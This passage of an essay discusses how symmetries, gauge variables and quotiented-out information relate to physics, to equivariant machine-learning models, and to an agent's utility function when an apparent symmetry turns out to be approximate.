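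Relaxing a symmetry also has a drawback. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes systems that favour a symmetry without strictly obeying it as better suited to data with noise, bias or broken symmetries. But *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) warns that a system which keeps this freedom after training can exploit accidental features of its training data and do worse when conditions change. It proposes breaking the symmetry during training and restoring it exactly before use. That makes sense if the symmetry is exact and enforcing it only makes training harder. If the world itself breaks the symmetry, restoring it brings back the error of treating it as exact.

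### Keeping the discarded variable

A symmetry that seems exact may turn out to be approximate, so an agent has reason to keep the information it would need to undo a quotient. Earman recommends removing gauge variables when we interpret a theory, but says we can keep them for developing it further. The electromagnetic potentials are redundant in empty space, yet physicists use them as what Rovelli calls "handles" to connect the electromagnetic field to other fields.

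On Galileo's ship, boosts stop being gauge when someone opens the cabin windows. Gryb's remedy is to put back the position and velocity of the cabin's centre of mass, which had been removed in the theory of the closed cabin. This works for the ship because we know which variables are missing and how they enter the equations. Gryb doesn't claim that we can extend every theory this way.

The same precaution applies to utility functions. When the agent that wanted to be as far right as possible in the corridor averaged its utilities over reflection, every cell got the same number, and nobody can work out the original utilities from that. If the agent later finds that the ends differ, it can return to its old goal only if it has kept the old utilities and a record of which cell was which. It needn't act on them in the meantime, so keeping them doesn't make it waste effort pursuing a difference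 that doesn't exist.

The quantity an agent restores may not be quite the one it gave up. When the windows open, the passengers restore the ship's velocity relative to the shore, not its velocity through absolute space. Similarly, an agent that discovers the thin gas around its probe should restore the probe's velocity relative to the gas. If it had once wanted the probe to be at absolute rest, it would still have to decide whether rest relative to the gas is what it wanted.
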